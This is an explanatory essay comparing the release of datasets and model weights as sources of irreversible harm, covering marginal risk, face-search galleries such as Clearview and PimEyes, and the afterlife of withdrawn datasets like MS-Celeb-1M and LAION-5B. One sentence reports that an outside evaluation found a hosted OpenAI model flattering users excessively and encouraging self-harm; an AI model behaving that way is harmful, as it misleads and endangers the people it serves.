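# Releasing datasets and releasing models as separate sources of irreversible AI harm

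## Datasets, weights and what makes a release irreversible

Organisations that build artificial intelligence release two main things to the public, data and models. A dataset is a collection of records, such as photographs, documents, genetic sequences or measurements, which people can read directly or use to train a model. A model is a program that has learned from data to perform a task, and its weights are the numbers it learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Datasets and weights are both stored as computer files, and once other people have downloaded them, the publisher usually cannot get them back. They can cause quite different harms. A published dataset may expose the people it describes or supply dangerous knowledge, while published weights let anyone use the model's skills.

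### How data becomes weights

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues with advisers from more than thirty countries and international organisations, describes training as repeated correction, in which an algorithm adjusts the connections when the model makes a mistake so that it does better.

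For a language model, an example is a stretch of text with the next word hidden. The model gives a probability to every possible next word. The loss, L, measures its error, and is higher when the model gave the right word a lower probability. For each weight w, the algorithm works out how L would change if w rose slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. The new value is w − η·∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, and the finished model's weights are a very long list of numbers. In general, no single number corresponds to any one record, although models memorise some training examples closely enough for people to recover them.

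Large datasets and the weights of large models can take up similar amounts of storage. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts The Pile, a well-known collection of training text, at 1,346 gigabytes. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from Meta, need about 810 gigabytes in their original precision. Either fits on a consumer hard drive. A person can open a text file on an old laptop, but running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight specialised chips at about $25,000 each, even in compressed form. Smaller models need much less hardware, and one with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

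Turning data into weights costs even more. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) estimated that training Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of chip time, or around $6 million at rental prices at the time. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Downloading the weights avoids this expense, but someone who downloads only the training data would still have to pay to train a model.

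### What a developer can publish

Developers can publish data without weights, weights without data, both, or neither. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not its training data is public. The data usually stays private, as it did with Meta's Llama 4 and with R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Fully open releases are rarer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a Swiss family of language models, uses that term for models released with their weights, data and training recipes, and counts its own among them. Many companies instead offer hosted access, which means they keep everything on their own machines and let people use the model through a website or a programming interface.

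Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, object to placing releases on one scale from closed to open, because data, code, weights and safety filters can each be open or closed separately, and each combination has its own consequences. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a paper on fully open search agents, points out that an organisation with only the weights can keep training the model but cannot easily rebuild it on a different mixture of data. Kapoor and colleagues observe that researchers cannot compare a model's biases with those of its training data if they have never seen the data.

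People also make new datasets and models from released ones. These derivatives include cropped subsets, relabelled versions and fine-tuned models (models given further training on new examples). The Pile went into many later datasets and models, including Meta's first LLaMA.

There are good reasons to publish. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues against releasing the weights of the most capable systems, but it acknowledges that open weights allow private local use, adaptation to neglected languages, reproducible research and independent auditing, and reduce dependence on a few firms. It objects to such releases because a company that hosts a model can watch for abuse, limit use, cut off a customer, update the safeguards or shut the model down, but can do none of this with a downloaded copy.

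### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call a release irreversible may mean any of three things. The release may be unrecallable, meaning the publisher can no longer find or delete the copies. The harm may be irreparable, meaning it would remain even if somebody deleted every copy. Or the release may have a long hazard lifetime, which is how long a copy keeps its power to do harm. A release can have one of these problems without having another.

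When writers on open weights call a release irreversible, they mostly mean that it cannot be recalled. For example, the French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a decentralized file-sharing system. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, described BitTorrent in 2024 as designed to evade control by any one party. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. In one, which the company hosted and could reverse, outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm. The other, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI could not have reversed its release whatever testers found. Data is no easier to recall. Several publishers of face datasets have withdrawn them, but this did not remove the copies already in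 circulation.

Even when a release cannot be recalled, it may not be equally available to everyone. Bengio and colleagues note that when a hosting site removes a model, many casual users will not find another copy, though determined ones will. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be served with legal demands. Such demands are less effective against a dataset, which needs only storage.

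Nobel and colleagues make the stronger claim that developers cannot simply patch weights as they patch software, because correcting a model trained on harmful data means retraining it from scratch. This seems too strong, since fine-tuning does change how a model behaves. The firmer obstacle is that a developer who publishes a corrected version cannot make anyone install it, and people who want the faulty version will keep it.

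A leaked list of passwords can't be recalled any more than a torrent can, but most of the harm is repairable. The people on the list can change their passwords, and the leaked ones then stop working, so most of the danger is short-lived. Some harm can remain, because some people never change a password or use the same one everywhere, and a thief may have got in before the change. A large enough list also shows how people choose passwords, which helps with guessing new ones.

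A leaked genome is a much worse case. Its owner cannot change it, so it stays accurate for life. It also partly describes their parents, siblings and children, who may never have agreed to any test. Deleting every copy would prevent further reading, but an employer who had already learned of a hereditary disease would still know. The release is therefore unrecallable and the harm irreparable, and the hazard lifetime extends past the owner's death.

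Irreparable harm does not require an irreversible release. If a clerk reads a patient's medical file and tells the patient's employer what is in it, the harm can't be undone, even though the hospital still has the only copy.

Nobody can recall the smallest Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 8 billion weights, but it is outdated, and anyone wanting help with a hard technical crime would pick something newer. *Apertus 1.5* compares it with Qwen3.5 9B, a 2026 model from Alibaba of nearly the same size. On a test of competition mathematics, the older model scores 36.6 per cent and the newer one 71.4. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, the older model scores 26.6 per cent, barely better than guessing, and the newer one 57.6.

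The old copy does today exactly what it did in 2024, and only its advantage over the alternatives has shrunk. Whether the danger fades therefore depends on the kind of harm. An old hacking tool becomes less effective as defenders improve, but someone making fake sexual images of a classmate has no defenders to overcome. Kapoor and colleagues expected people to keep misusing already-released image models this way, whatever safeguards later models have, because the old ones run on a phone or a laptop and work well enough.

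Deleting every copy of such a model, if that were possible, would prevent new images but would not undo the existing ones. Most of the harm from releasing weights comes from how people later use them, while much of the harm from releasing a genome happens when somebody reads the file.

### Where weights fit among information hazards

*Information Hazards*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2011, well before large open models existed, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom distinguishes some of these hazards by the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard lies in a general idea without the details, such as the idea that nuclear fission could drive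 a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. He also describes an attention hazard, in which someone raises the risk just by pointing out the most potent information that is already public.

Datasets fit this scheme easily. The pathogen sequence is Bostrom's own example, and a leaked genome or a file of home addresses is also a data hazard because it can harm the particular people it identifies. Weights fit less well. They are specific data, a file of numbers, but the harm comes from running them, and nobody learns how to do anything by reading them. It is also hard to say what it would mean for a list of connection strengths to be true.

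A nearer match may be what Bostrom calls an information infrastructure misuse hazard, where a system works as its builders intended but serves a harmful purpose. His examples were government databases and the personal records that search companies hold. Those systems have an operator who could switch them off, whereas each copy of a downloaded model has its own operator. His separate category of artificial intelligence hazard covers threats from a program's own cognitive sophistication, not from a person misusing it. Weights are probably best described as a mix, spreading like a data hazard and causing harm like misused infrastructure. A release can also create an idea hazard, because a working model is proof that others can build one, and taking the model down doesn't remove that proof.

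The danger from a hazardous dataset is limited by its reader's skill. Bostrom pointed out in 2011 that the genomes of Ebola, smallpox and the 1918 influenza virus were already in the public domain, while machines for synthesising DNA were becoming better and easier to obtain. The danger from these files had grown even though their contents hadn't changed, so a data hazard doesn't always decline with time. A capable model could prolong the danger of an old dataset by supplying some of the expertise that its holder lacks.

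### Marginal risk

How much harm should anyone attribute to a release, when so much is already available? The usual answer is its marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it:

1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how serious the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
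4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its steps for assessing the risk that open models add to seven published studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. In its own preliminary estimates, open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but a good deal to the risk from fake sexual images.

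How risky a release looks depends on the baseline. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with open-weight models already available for download, including DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), the company's account of that work, explains that OpenAI gave the comparison extra weight because it would have no meaningful way to intervene after release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one test of practical biological know-how, gpt-oss-120b came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's closed frontier model, and R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. By that measure gpt-oss added little to what people could already download, though the same score would look more worrying if no such models had been available.

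This is the main weakness of the method, since each release raises the baseline of risk against which the next is judged. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases can compound. If twenty successive releases each raised some risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the risk would end at more than two and a half times its starting level, even though each increase had looked acceptable. NTIA, which adopted marginal risk as its framework, also cautioned that distributing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist. An estimate made on release day can also go out of date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses R1 to show that stronger reasoning makes misuse more feasible if the model remains easy to trick, and that later fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

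Developers need to ask for each dataset and model separately how much its release would add to what is already public, because the baseline is different for data. If three equivalent models are already on the internet, a fourth adds little. But the leak of a million genomes does not reduce the harm of leaking another person's. A dataset of hazardous knowledge is more like a model, because reprinting a recipe that is already in the library adds little. Even then, "already public" is a weaker defence than it sounds. Gathering scattered public items into one searchable file creates something new, partly for the reason Bostrom gave under attention hazard.

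*Apertus 1.5* is a fully open release that includes both weights and training data. Its larger version trails the strongest open-weight models of its day on most tests, which suggests that its weights add little capability for misuse. These test results don't show whether the training data exposes anyone.

It remains open whether releasing a dataset and releasing a model differ in kind, in degree, or not at all once people have copied the files. The case for no difference is that the publisher loses control of either file in the same way and just as completely. A difference in degree looks plausible because the categories overlap, since models memorise records and datasets are used to train models. The argument for a difference in kind is that a dataset can harm an identifiable person as soon as someone reads it, whereas weights harm nobody until someone uses them, and newer weights may supersede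 them. The answer affects which precautions make sense. Staged release, in which a developer widens access step by step and can stop between steps, assumes that early problems will give warning of worse ones. That assumption is reasonable for harm from a model's capabilities, but less so for harm from disclosing a secret.

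## Scraped face databases: what the photographs do and what the recogniser does

A face search uses a dataset and a model, and either can spread without the other, so it is a good case for comparing the harm each one does. The dataset is the gallery of labelled faces that the search compares with a new photograph. The model is the recogniser, which turns faces into numbers that a computer can compare.

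### How a face search works

Clearview AI is an American company that copies photographs from public websites and sells searches of them. British judges have examined its system in detail, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) describes the main steps:

1. Detect: software looks for a face in each picture, and Clearview discards scraped pictures that have none.
2. Encode: the recogniser turns the face into a vector, a long list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should give similar vectors.
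3. Compare: the system measures how close the new vector is to the vectors in the gallery.
4. Rank: it lists the closest pictures, nearest first. Clearview shows up to 120, each with a link to the page it came from.

A common measure of closeness between vectors a and b is the cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The operator sets a threshold, and any pair that scores above it counts as a match. Clearview marks very close results with a green circle and weaker ones with an amber circle. It leaves the customer to decide whether a result shows the same person as the searched photograph.

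The recogniser can encode the face of someone who was never in its training data, but that person's name has to come from the gallery or from the web page the gallery links to.

The photographs in a gallery are more useful to a thief than the vectors, because anyone with the photographs can make new vectors using whatever recogniser they have. The tribunal found that Clearview's vectors don't work in any other system. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports the same of the industry generally, with each developer using its own format and systems exchanging faces as images. The report comes from NIST, the US standards institute, which runs the main public tests of face recognition.

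### False matches

If a recogniser wrongly matches a fraction f of pairs of faces from different people, searching a gallery of N faces gives about N × f false matches. With 10 million faces and a false-match rate of one in a million, each search returns about ten strangers, plus the person's own picture if it is in the gallery. A recogniser with a false-match rate ten times lower returns about one stranger.

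A false match rate of one in a million is a realistic setting for comparing two photographs, and ROC, an American vendor, quotes its NIST results at that rate. It is less suitable for searching a huge gallery. London's police are starting to give officers phones that check a face against about one million custody images, according to Inforrm's *Law and Media Round Up* (2026). At that rate, each search would produce about one false match. Clearview had more than 20 billion images in October 2022, so a search of its database at the same rate would produce about 20,000 false matches.

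An operator can reduce false matches by raising the threshold, but the search will then miss more of the people it should find. Grother and colleagues measured this trade-off on police portraits of 12 million people. When a recogniser only had to rank the right person first, the best one failed in 0.45 per cent of searches. They then set the threshold so that only one in a thousand searches for people outside the gallery would return anyone, which is roughly one false match in 12 billion comparisons. At that threshold, the best recogniser missed 10.7 per cent of the people who were in the gallery. A better recogniser lets the operator reduce false matches without missing more people.

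### Why an old gallery becomes more powerful

In 2018 NIST exactly repeated a 2013 test that searched police portraits of 1.6 million people. The best recogniser of 2013 had left the right person out of its top twenty matches in 2.9 per cent of searches. Grother and colleagues found that the best recogniser of 2018 did so in 0.15 per cent, and they attributed the improvement to neural networks. Recognisers are still improving. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its errors in searching visa and border photographs fell by more than 40 per cent between its 2025 and 2026 entries to NIST's tests.

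Someone who copied a gallery in 2013 could therefore search it much more successfully five years later without adding any pictures. Photographs that were once too blurred or badly lit to match may become usable. Ageing makes old photographs harder to match, and the NIST team attributed much of the remaining error to long-term ageing and injury. Still, a publisher who releases face photographs because current software can't identify anyone in them is also relying on future software being unable to.

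### Publishing only one of the two

An organisation that publishes a face gallery but keeps its recogniser private still comes close to releasing the whole search system. If the gallery contains ten million faces with names and links, the people in it are exposed at once, because anyone can look them up by name. An abuser would still need a recogniser to identify a stranger from a photograph, but free ones are easy to download. Computing power is not much of an obstacle either, since ROC advertises a search of 12 million faces in 1.45 seconds on modest hardware.

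The risk from leaked face photographs depends heavily on whether names or links come with them. Arntz (2026), in *9 million images of people’s faces exposed by reverse lookup service*, describes a database that ClarityCheck, a people-finder service, had left open. If the photographs in such a leak have no labels, a match shows only that a face is in the database, although a better-labelled gallery could later supply the name.

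If the organisation publishes the recogniser but keeps the gallery, the recogniser identifies nobody on its own, and an abuser has to find faces to search. A firm's staff page may be enough for a stalker who wants to know which of its employees he saw on a train. Naming any stranger in any city would take a gallery of millions of faces, and building one is far harder than downloading a recogniser.

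Most private abusers have more trouble getting a gallery of named faces than a recogniser. A government, however, may already have named passport or identity-card photographs of almost every adult and lack only a good recogniser. Publishing one could then expose a whole population to identification at protests, including people with no connection to the release.

A company can also keep both the photographs and the recogniser and sell searches, as Clearview does. Its customers then need neither, so the harm can spread widely without any release. A court can, at least in principle, order the company to stop.

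### How researchers collected faces

Photographs are also used to train recognisers, whether or not they are in a gallery. *Origins and Endpoints of Image Training Datasets Created "In the Wild"* (Harvey, 2021) explains how universities came to collect face photographs. Google and Facebook had private collections of hundreds of millions of face images, which academics couldn't use. In 2007 researchers introduced Labeled Faces in the Wild, 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people. Its success encouraged dozens of other datasets, many made without asking the people pictured.

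At Duke University, eight surveillance cameras filmed 2,000 students walking to and from classes for a 2016 dataset called Duke MTMC. In Colorado Springs, researchers funded by US defence and intelligence agencies photographed more than 1,700 students and staff from an office window with an 800-millimetre lens. A Stanford researcher took 11,917 images from a San Francisco café's live camera and called the dataset Brainwash.

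The largest sets came from the web. MegaFace, from the University of Washington, has about 4.75 million faces of 672,057 people, taken from albums on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M has 10 million images of 100,000 people, and a list of a million people Microsoft hoped recognisers would learn to identify. Its "celebrities" include journalists, academics and critics of surveillance such as Shoshana Zuboff.

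Harvey and his collaborator Jules LaPlace traced where these datasets went. For each one, they read the papers that cited it to check whether the work would have required the images themselves. They excluded papers that only mentioned the dataset or used a model someone else had trained on it. They then located the users by the institutions listed on the papers. The method gives good evidence of use, but it misses any company or agency that used the images and published nothing.

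More than 100 papers had used Duke MTMC, and over twice as many of its citations came from China as from the United States. One of these papers, published in 2018, used the Duke footage in experiments on tracking a person across cameras. It was written by staff of SenseNets and SenseTime, Chinese companies that have both supplied technology for monitoring Uighur Muslims. Researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology used the café images. A records request by the *New York Times* reporter Kashmir Hill identified MegaFace users whom papers alone might not have revealed, including the Turkish and Danish police, the arms company Northrop Grumman and Hoan Ton-That, a founder of Clearview.

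This shows who used the images, but not how much the images helped. SenseTime might have trained equally well on other footage, and a research paper doesn't establish that the Duke students' images went into any product the police used. If the images did, the students were probably not the people most harmed. Training on someone's face may make a recogniser slightly better at finding everyone, whereas adding the face to a gallery lets the recogniser find that person. The students had still lost any say in what their images helped to build.

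Microsoft, Duke and Stanford took their face datasets offline in 2019 after a *Financial Times* investigation, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*. Other researchers kept using copies of the Microsoft and Duke datasets.

### Clearview AI

Clearview's gallery is much larger than any of these research datasets. In 2022 it was growing by an estimated 75 million images a day. Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* ("60 billion faces") takes its title from a more recent figure for the gallery's size. Clearview originally sold searches to private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. According to Judge Hamilton's opinion in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), its only customers in the United States since a 2022 settlement at the latest have been government agencies and their contractors. In 2022 it also had clients in Panama, Brazil,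 Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), fined Clearview £7,552,800 and served it with an enforcement notice in May 2022. A tribunal overturned both in 2023, ruling that the ICO had no jurisdiction over a foreign company's work for foreign police. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025, and two months later it gave Clearview permission to appeal (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

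The Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026, and by early December there was no reported judgment. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three issues: whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour in Britain, whether its processing is closely enough related to its customers' monitoring, and whether working for foreign states exempts it. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview broke the law. More than four years after the fine, the courts have settled only part of the dispute over who may impose it.

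In the United States, the strongest claims came under an Illinois law on biometric data. Clearview's 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union permanently barred it from giving private parties access except in compliance with that law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. The proposed settlement of a separate nationwide class action offered class members the value of a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, but set no new limits on what the company did.

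Public Citizen, an advocacy group that represented two objectors, argued that this made people endorse the activity they had called unlawful. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement for a different reason. Illinois residents would have received ten shares each and people in most other states one, but nobody had represented the second group when the lawyers agreed on the split. The court saw no inherent problem in a settlement that left the business as it was.

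There is no public evidence that Clearview has removed British residents from its gallery. In Illinois, it blocked searches of photographs whose data placed them in the state, and stopped making vectors from new photographs that showed signs of coming from there. Blocking a photograph does not delete it, and most photographs don't record where they were taken. When Clearview checked 3 billion of its images in January 2022, only 2 per cent had location data, so an Illinois resident could easily remain searchable through the other 98 per cent.

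The same gap in the data would make it hard to find and delete the records of everyone who lives in Britain. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's argument that a deletion order could end its business, and this difficulty may be part of the reason for that argument. Even after a deletion, the crawler can collect the same photograph again if it is still online, unless the company keeps some record of the face in order to reject it.

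As far as the public record shows, Clearview's main gallery is still on systems that the company runs or rents, and Clearview could stop offering searches at any time. The case is therefore more a failure to make one company change the copy it controls than a failure to recall copies.

### PimEyes

Clearview restricts who can be a customer, but PimEyes sells face searches to the public. It promises results in under five seconds from billions of images. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* presents the service as a way for people to find their own photographs and protect their privacy. People can use it to look for stolen or intimate pictures of themselves, but it also accepts pictures of anyone else.

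*Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* ("A ban that nobody enforces"; Köver, 2026) reports that a subscription in Germany costs €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day. At full use, each search costs about one and a half cents. The results link to the pages where the photographs appear, and those pages often lead to a name, an employer or a home town. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, warns that this invites stalking and intimidation.

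PimEyes, which now belongs to a Georgian businessman, has stayed online despite an EU ban, in force since February 2025, on building face databases by untargeted scraping. Germany didn't appoint an authority to enforce the ban until summer 2026. Köver found that the authority had received one complaint about PimEyes and would not say whether it was investigating. PimEyes says it complies with European data protection law. It offers an opt-out, but people have to learn that the service exists and then opt out themselves.

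### Were the photographs already public?

Both companies can answer, with some justification, that they only search what people have already put online. Clearview doesn't break into private accounts, and the American appeals court noted that nobody in the class action had accused it of obtaining pictures by hacking or deception. Ordinary search engines also copy public pages without asking each person on them. Police use Clearview to identify victims of crime as well as suspects. A rule against collecting any public photograph would stop much harmless research, and Harvey himself thinks some public image datasets may serve the public interest.

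A photograph on a public page is usually hard to find without knowing the person's name or where to look. With a gallery and a recogniser, someone can start with an unknown face and find the name. A support group's page might include a photograph of a woman who didn't post it or know it was taken. Before these tools existed, anyone who opened the page could see her, but she could still be anonymous to a man who saw her on the street.

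Collecting photographs also links facts that were harmless separately. The Upper Tribunal repeats the earlier tribunal's list of what sample Clearview searches had revealed, including people's relationships, home area, job, drinking habits and whether police had arrested them. Each of those facts might have been on a different site. Clearview also stores its own copy of each picture, so deleting a photograph from a social network doesn't remove it from Clearview's gallery.

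The British judges disagreed about whether building such a gallery counts as monitoring by itself. The first tribunal thought it did not, because turning faces into vectors and sorting them was a mathematical exercise that revealed nothing about anyone's behaviour. In its view, only the customers monitored people, when they ran searches. The Upper Tribunal read the law more broadly and held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing information for possible later use can be monitoring even if no human is watching.

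The only reason to sort billions of faces by similarity is to let someone search for one of them later, and the people in the gallery can't know when that will happen or who will do it. The first tribunal was right that a vector doesn't show what a person did last week, but these people still lose most of their anonymity when a company assembles the gallery, and they lose more with each better recogniser.

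## What happens after a dataset is withdrawn

Withdrawing a dataset may cut off supply, so that people who want the data can't get it. It may also signal that using the data is wrong, which gives journals and conferences a reason to refuse work based on it. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) drew this distinction in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*. They examined how well the retractions of Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's Duke MTMC, both in April 2019, had achieved each effect.

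### Two retractions, one year on

Peng and colleagues listed the derivatives they knew of, then collected the papers that cited either the original datasets or the derivatives. They found about 1,400 papers for each dataset and read a fifth of them to see which had used the images. They also sampled papers on Labeled Faces in the Wild, which had not been retracted, bringing the total to 946. Papers often cited a dataset without using it. Of the 275 papers in the Duke sample, 114 had used the footage or a derivative.

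| | MS-Celeb-1M | Duke MTMC |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the original still online | On Academic Torrents and Archive.org | None found |
| Derived datasets still online with original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories still offering models trained on it | 20 | None found |
| Uses in the sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |
| Original web page | Filler text | Error message |

If the samples were representative, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives about 270 times and the Duke footage about 365 times. The true figures may be higher, because the team kept finding derivatives that were not on its list and, like Harvey, could not count users who published nothing. But work on some of the 2020 papers must have begun before April 2019, so those papers are weaker evidence that researchers ignored the retractions.

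Duke had apparently got its original files off the internet, yet researchers used its footage more than Microsoft's pictures. They mostly relied on DukeMTMC-ReID, a derivative that had become much more popular than the original dataset. It is a set of cropped images for testing whether software can recognise the same person on different cameras. Its makers built it, apparently automatically, from the outlines and labels that came with the original.

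Derivatives can also add new harms. Across the three datasets, Peng and colleagues counted 41 derivatives, including trained models, and judged that 21 enabled a new and ethically doubtful application. Seven added labels to people's pictures, including gender, race and "attractiveness". But a derivative can also avoid a fault in the original dataset. The creators of Tiny Images, a huge collection of small web pictures, retracted it after the researchers Prabhu and Birhane criticised its offensive labels and the lack of consent from the people pictured. CIFAR-10, a well-known subset, has only ten harmless labels, such as "truck" and "frog", though nobody asked its photographers or subjects for consent either.

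The two retractions were also unclear. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over". One of the Duke dataset's creators apologised unofficially for breaking the university's rules on research with human subjects. A student who found a copy of either dataset in 2020 would have seen no notice from its publisher to stop using it. A missing web page is ambiguous, since publishers also remove datasets for routine reasons. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (Chen, Yoshida and Takada, 2023) attributes MegaFace's disappearance to the end of its competition.

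### Licences

Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and prohibited redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that released models trained on the dataset. Only three of the repositories carried the non-commercial restriction, and the other 18 had licences that allowed commercial use.

It isn't clear whether those 18 broke the licence, because its terms did not specify how they applied to trained models. ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs also restricted to non-commercial use, has caused similar confusion. A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building neural networks, wrote that weights trained on such data might be "derivative enough to be ok for commercial use", but could not give an official answer. A company that trained its own model on ImageNet for profit would fairly clearly violate the terms, but it could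 get much the same benefit with less legal risk by downloading a model someone else had trained. Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use anecdotal, as it comes largely from 14 online discussions. They suggest that dataset licences state explicitly what people may do with models trained on the data.

Withdrawing a dataset can make its licence terms harder to find. Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M site held the only official copy of the dataset's licence, so after Microsoft took the site down, anyone who found the images on a file-sharing site might not learn that the licence forbade redistribution. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) checked 3,338 datasets and found that 96.5 per cent had no licence file. Some of these may state their terms on a description page, but those terms are easier to lose when someone copies only the files.

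### Did people eventually stop?

In December 2022, Chen and colleagues found four GitHub projects using MS-Celeb-1M, compared with the 21 that Peng's team had reported. They concluded that the use of withdrawn datasets was declining. That may be true, but the two counts came from different kinds of search.

Peng's team identified six types of model that developers commonly trained on MS-Celeb-1M, then looked for repositories offering trained versions and found 21. Chen's team searched GitHub for the dataset's name, which produced only tools for cleaning the data, and then searched Google for the name plus "GitHub". This gave 13 repositories, four of which were machine learning systems that used the dataset. A search by name would easily miss a repository that offers a trained model but mentions its training data only in passing or under the name of a cleaned-up derivative, "MS1MV2". The drop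 from 21 to four therefore does not show that 17 projects disappeared, and measuring a decline would require repeating Peng's search.

A more informative figure from Chen and colleagues is that six (about 5 per cent) of the 116 popular image-analysis repositories that stated which datasets they used had used a withdrawn one. This figure covers only developers open enough to name their data.

Some researchers were still using both datasets years later. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025), a survey of face datasets, lists MS-Celeb-1M as unavailable from its original source but adds that people frequently redistribute such datasets online. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses MS1MV2 and acknowledges that the people pictured never gave individual consent. It tests privacy tools for hiding people's identities in photographs, and it restricts who may download its own release.

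Use of the Duke footage has been especially persistent. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* (2025) notes that some researchers still use it despite the retraction, and itself compares methods on it because it is one of the two datasets used most in the studies reviewed. That popularity probably explains much of its continued use. Researchers show that a new method is better by reporting its score on the same test as older methods, so dropping the Duke footage would make their results harder to compare. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) uses three versions of the footage among its six tests. The researchers evidently knew that something was wrong with the data, since they withheld the related code and trained weights on ethical and legal grounds.

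These papers show that people still use withdrawn datasets, but not how common this is. Better substitutes may reduce this use. *Beyond Real Faces* reports that face recognisers trained on the best computer-generated faces now match or beat those trained on CASIA-WebFace, an older and fairly small set of real faces. That helps developers who need training data, but researchers who want to compare a new method with ten years of published scores still have a reason to use the withdrawn data.

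### LAION-5B

The most closely watched withdrawal since MS-Celeb-1M has been that of LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. The dataset lists links to more than 5 billion captioned images on the web, and developers used it to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in the dataset, 1,008 of which outside experts had confirmed, according to 404 Media. LAION took the dataset down the same day, along with every derivative it could find, and urged everyone who had a copy to delete or clean it.

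LAION (2024) describes how it then cleaned the list without opening any suspect link. It used hashes, which are short codes computed from files and are always the same for identical files. British and Canadian child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse images and links, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes it had computed from its own pictures early in 2023, and removed 2,236 matching links. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported as possibly revealing private information about children.

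LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to abuse images, because many of those links probably no longer worked. That bound covers only exact matches to images the organisations already knew about. Hash matching can't find an image nobody has reported, and even resizing a picture changes this kind of hash. Thiel's higher count of suspected instances came partly from methods that can recognise altered copies.

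In August 2024 LAION published the cleaned list as Re-LAION-5B, which people can download after giving their affiliation and agreeing to use it for research. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new list and delete the links that are missing. They can't tell from this comparison which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other links.

A list of links is easier to neutralise than a collection of pictures. If a website deletes an image, the link stops working in every copy of LAION-5B, including copies LAION doesn't know about. By LAION's estimate, about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were already dead. But anyone who had downloaded the pictures to train a model still had them, and other lists overlapped with LAION-5B. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines one of these, DataComp CommonPool, a later dataset built from the same source that shares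 much of LAION-5B's content. Withdrawing LAION-5B could not by itself remove a link from CommonPool.

### Models trained on withdrawn data

Cleaning the list also did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Thiel praised LAION's work but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce abuse images, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The day before LAION's announcement, Runway ML removed an older version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Stanford had called that version the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Runway described the removal as a planned retirement of old research models. Like Microsoft in 2019, it did not tell users whether to stop using their copies. It is hard to know how much of the model's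 ability came from the illegal pictures, since they were a tiny fraction of its training data.

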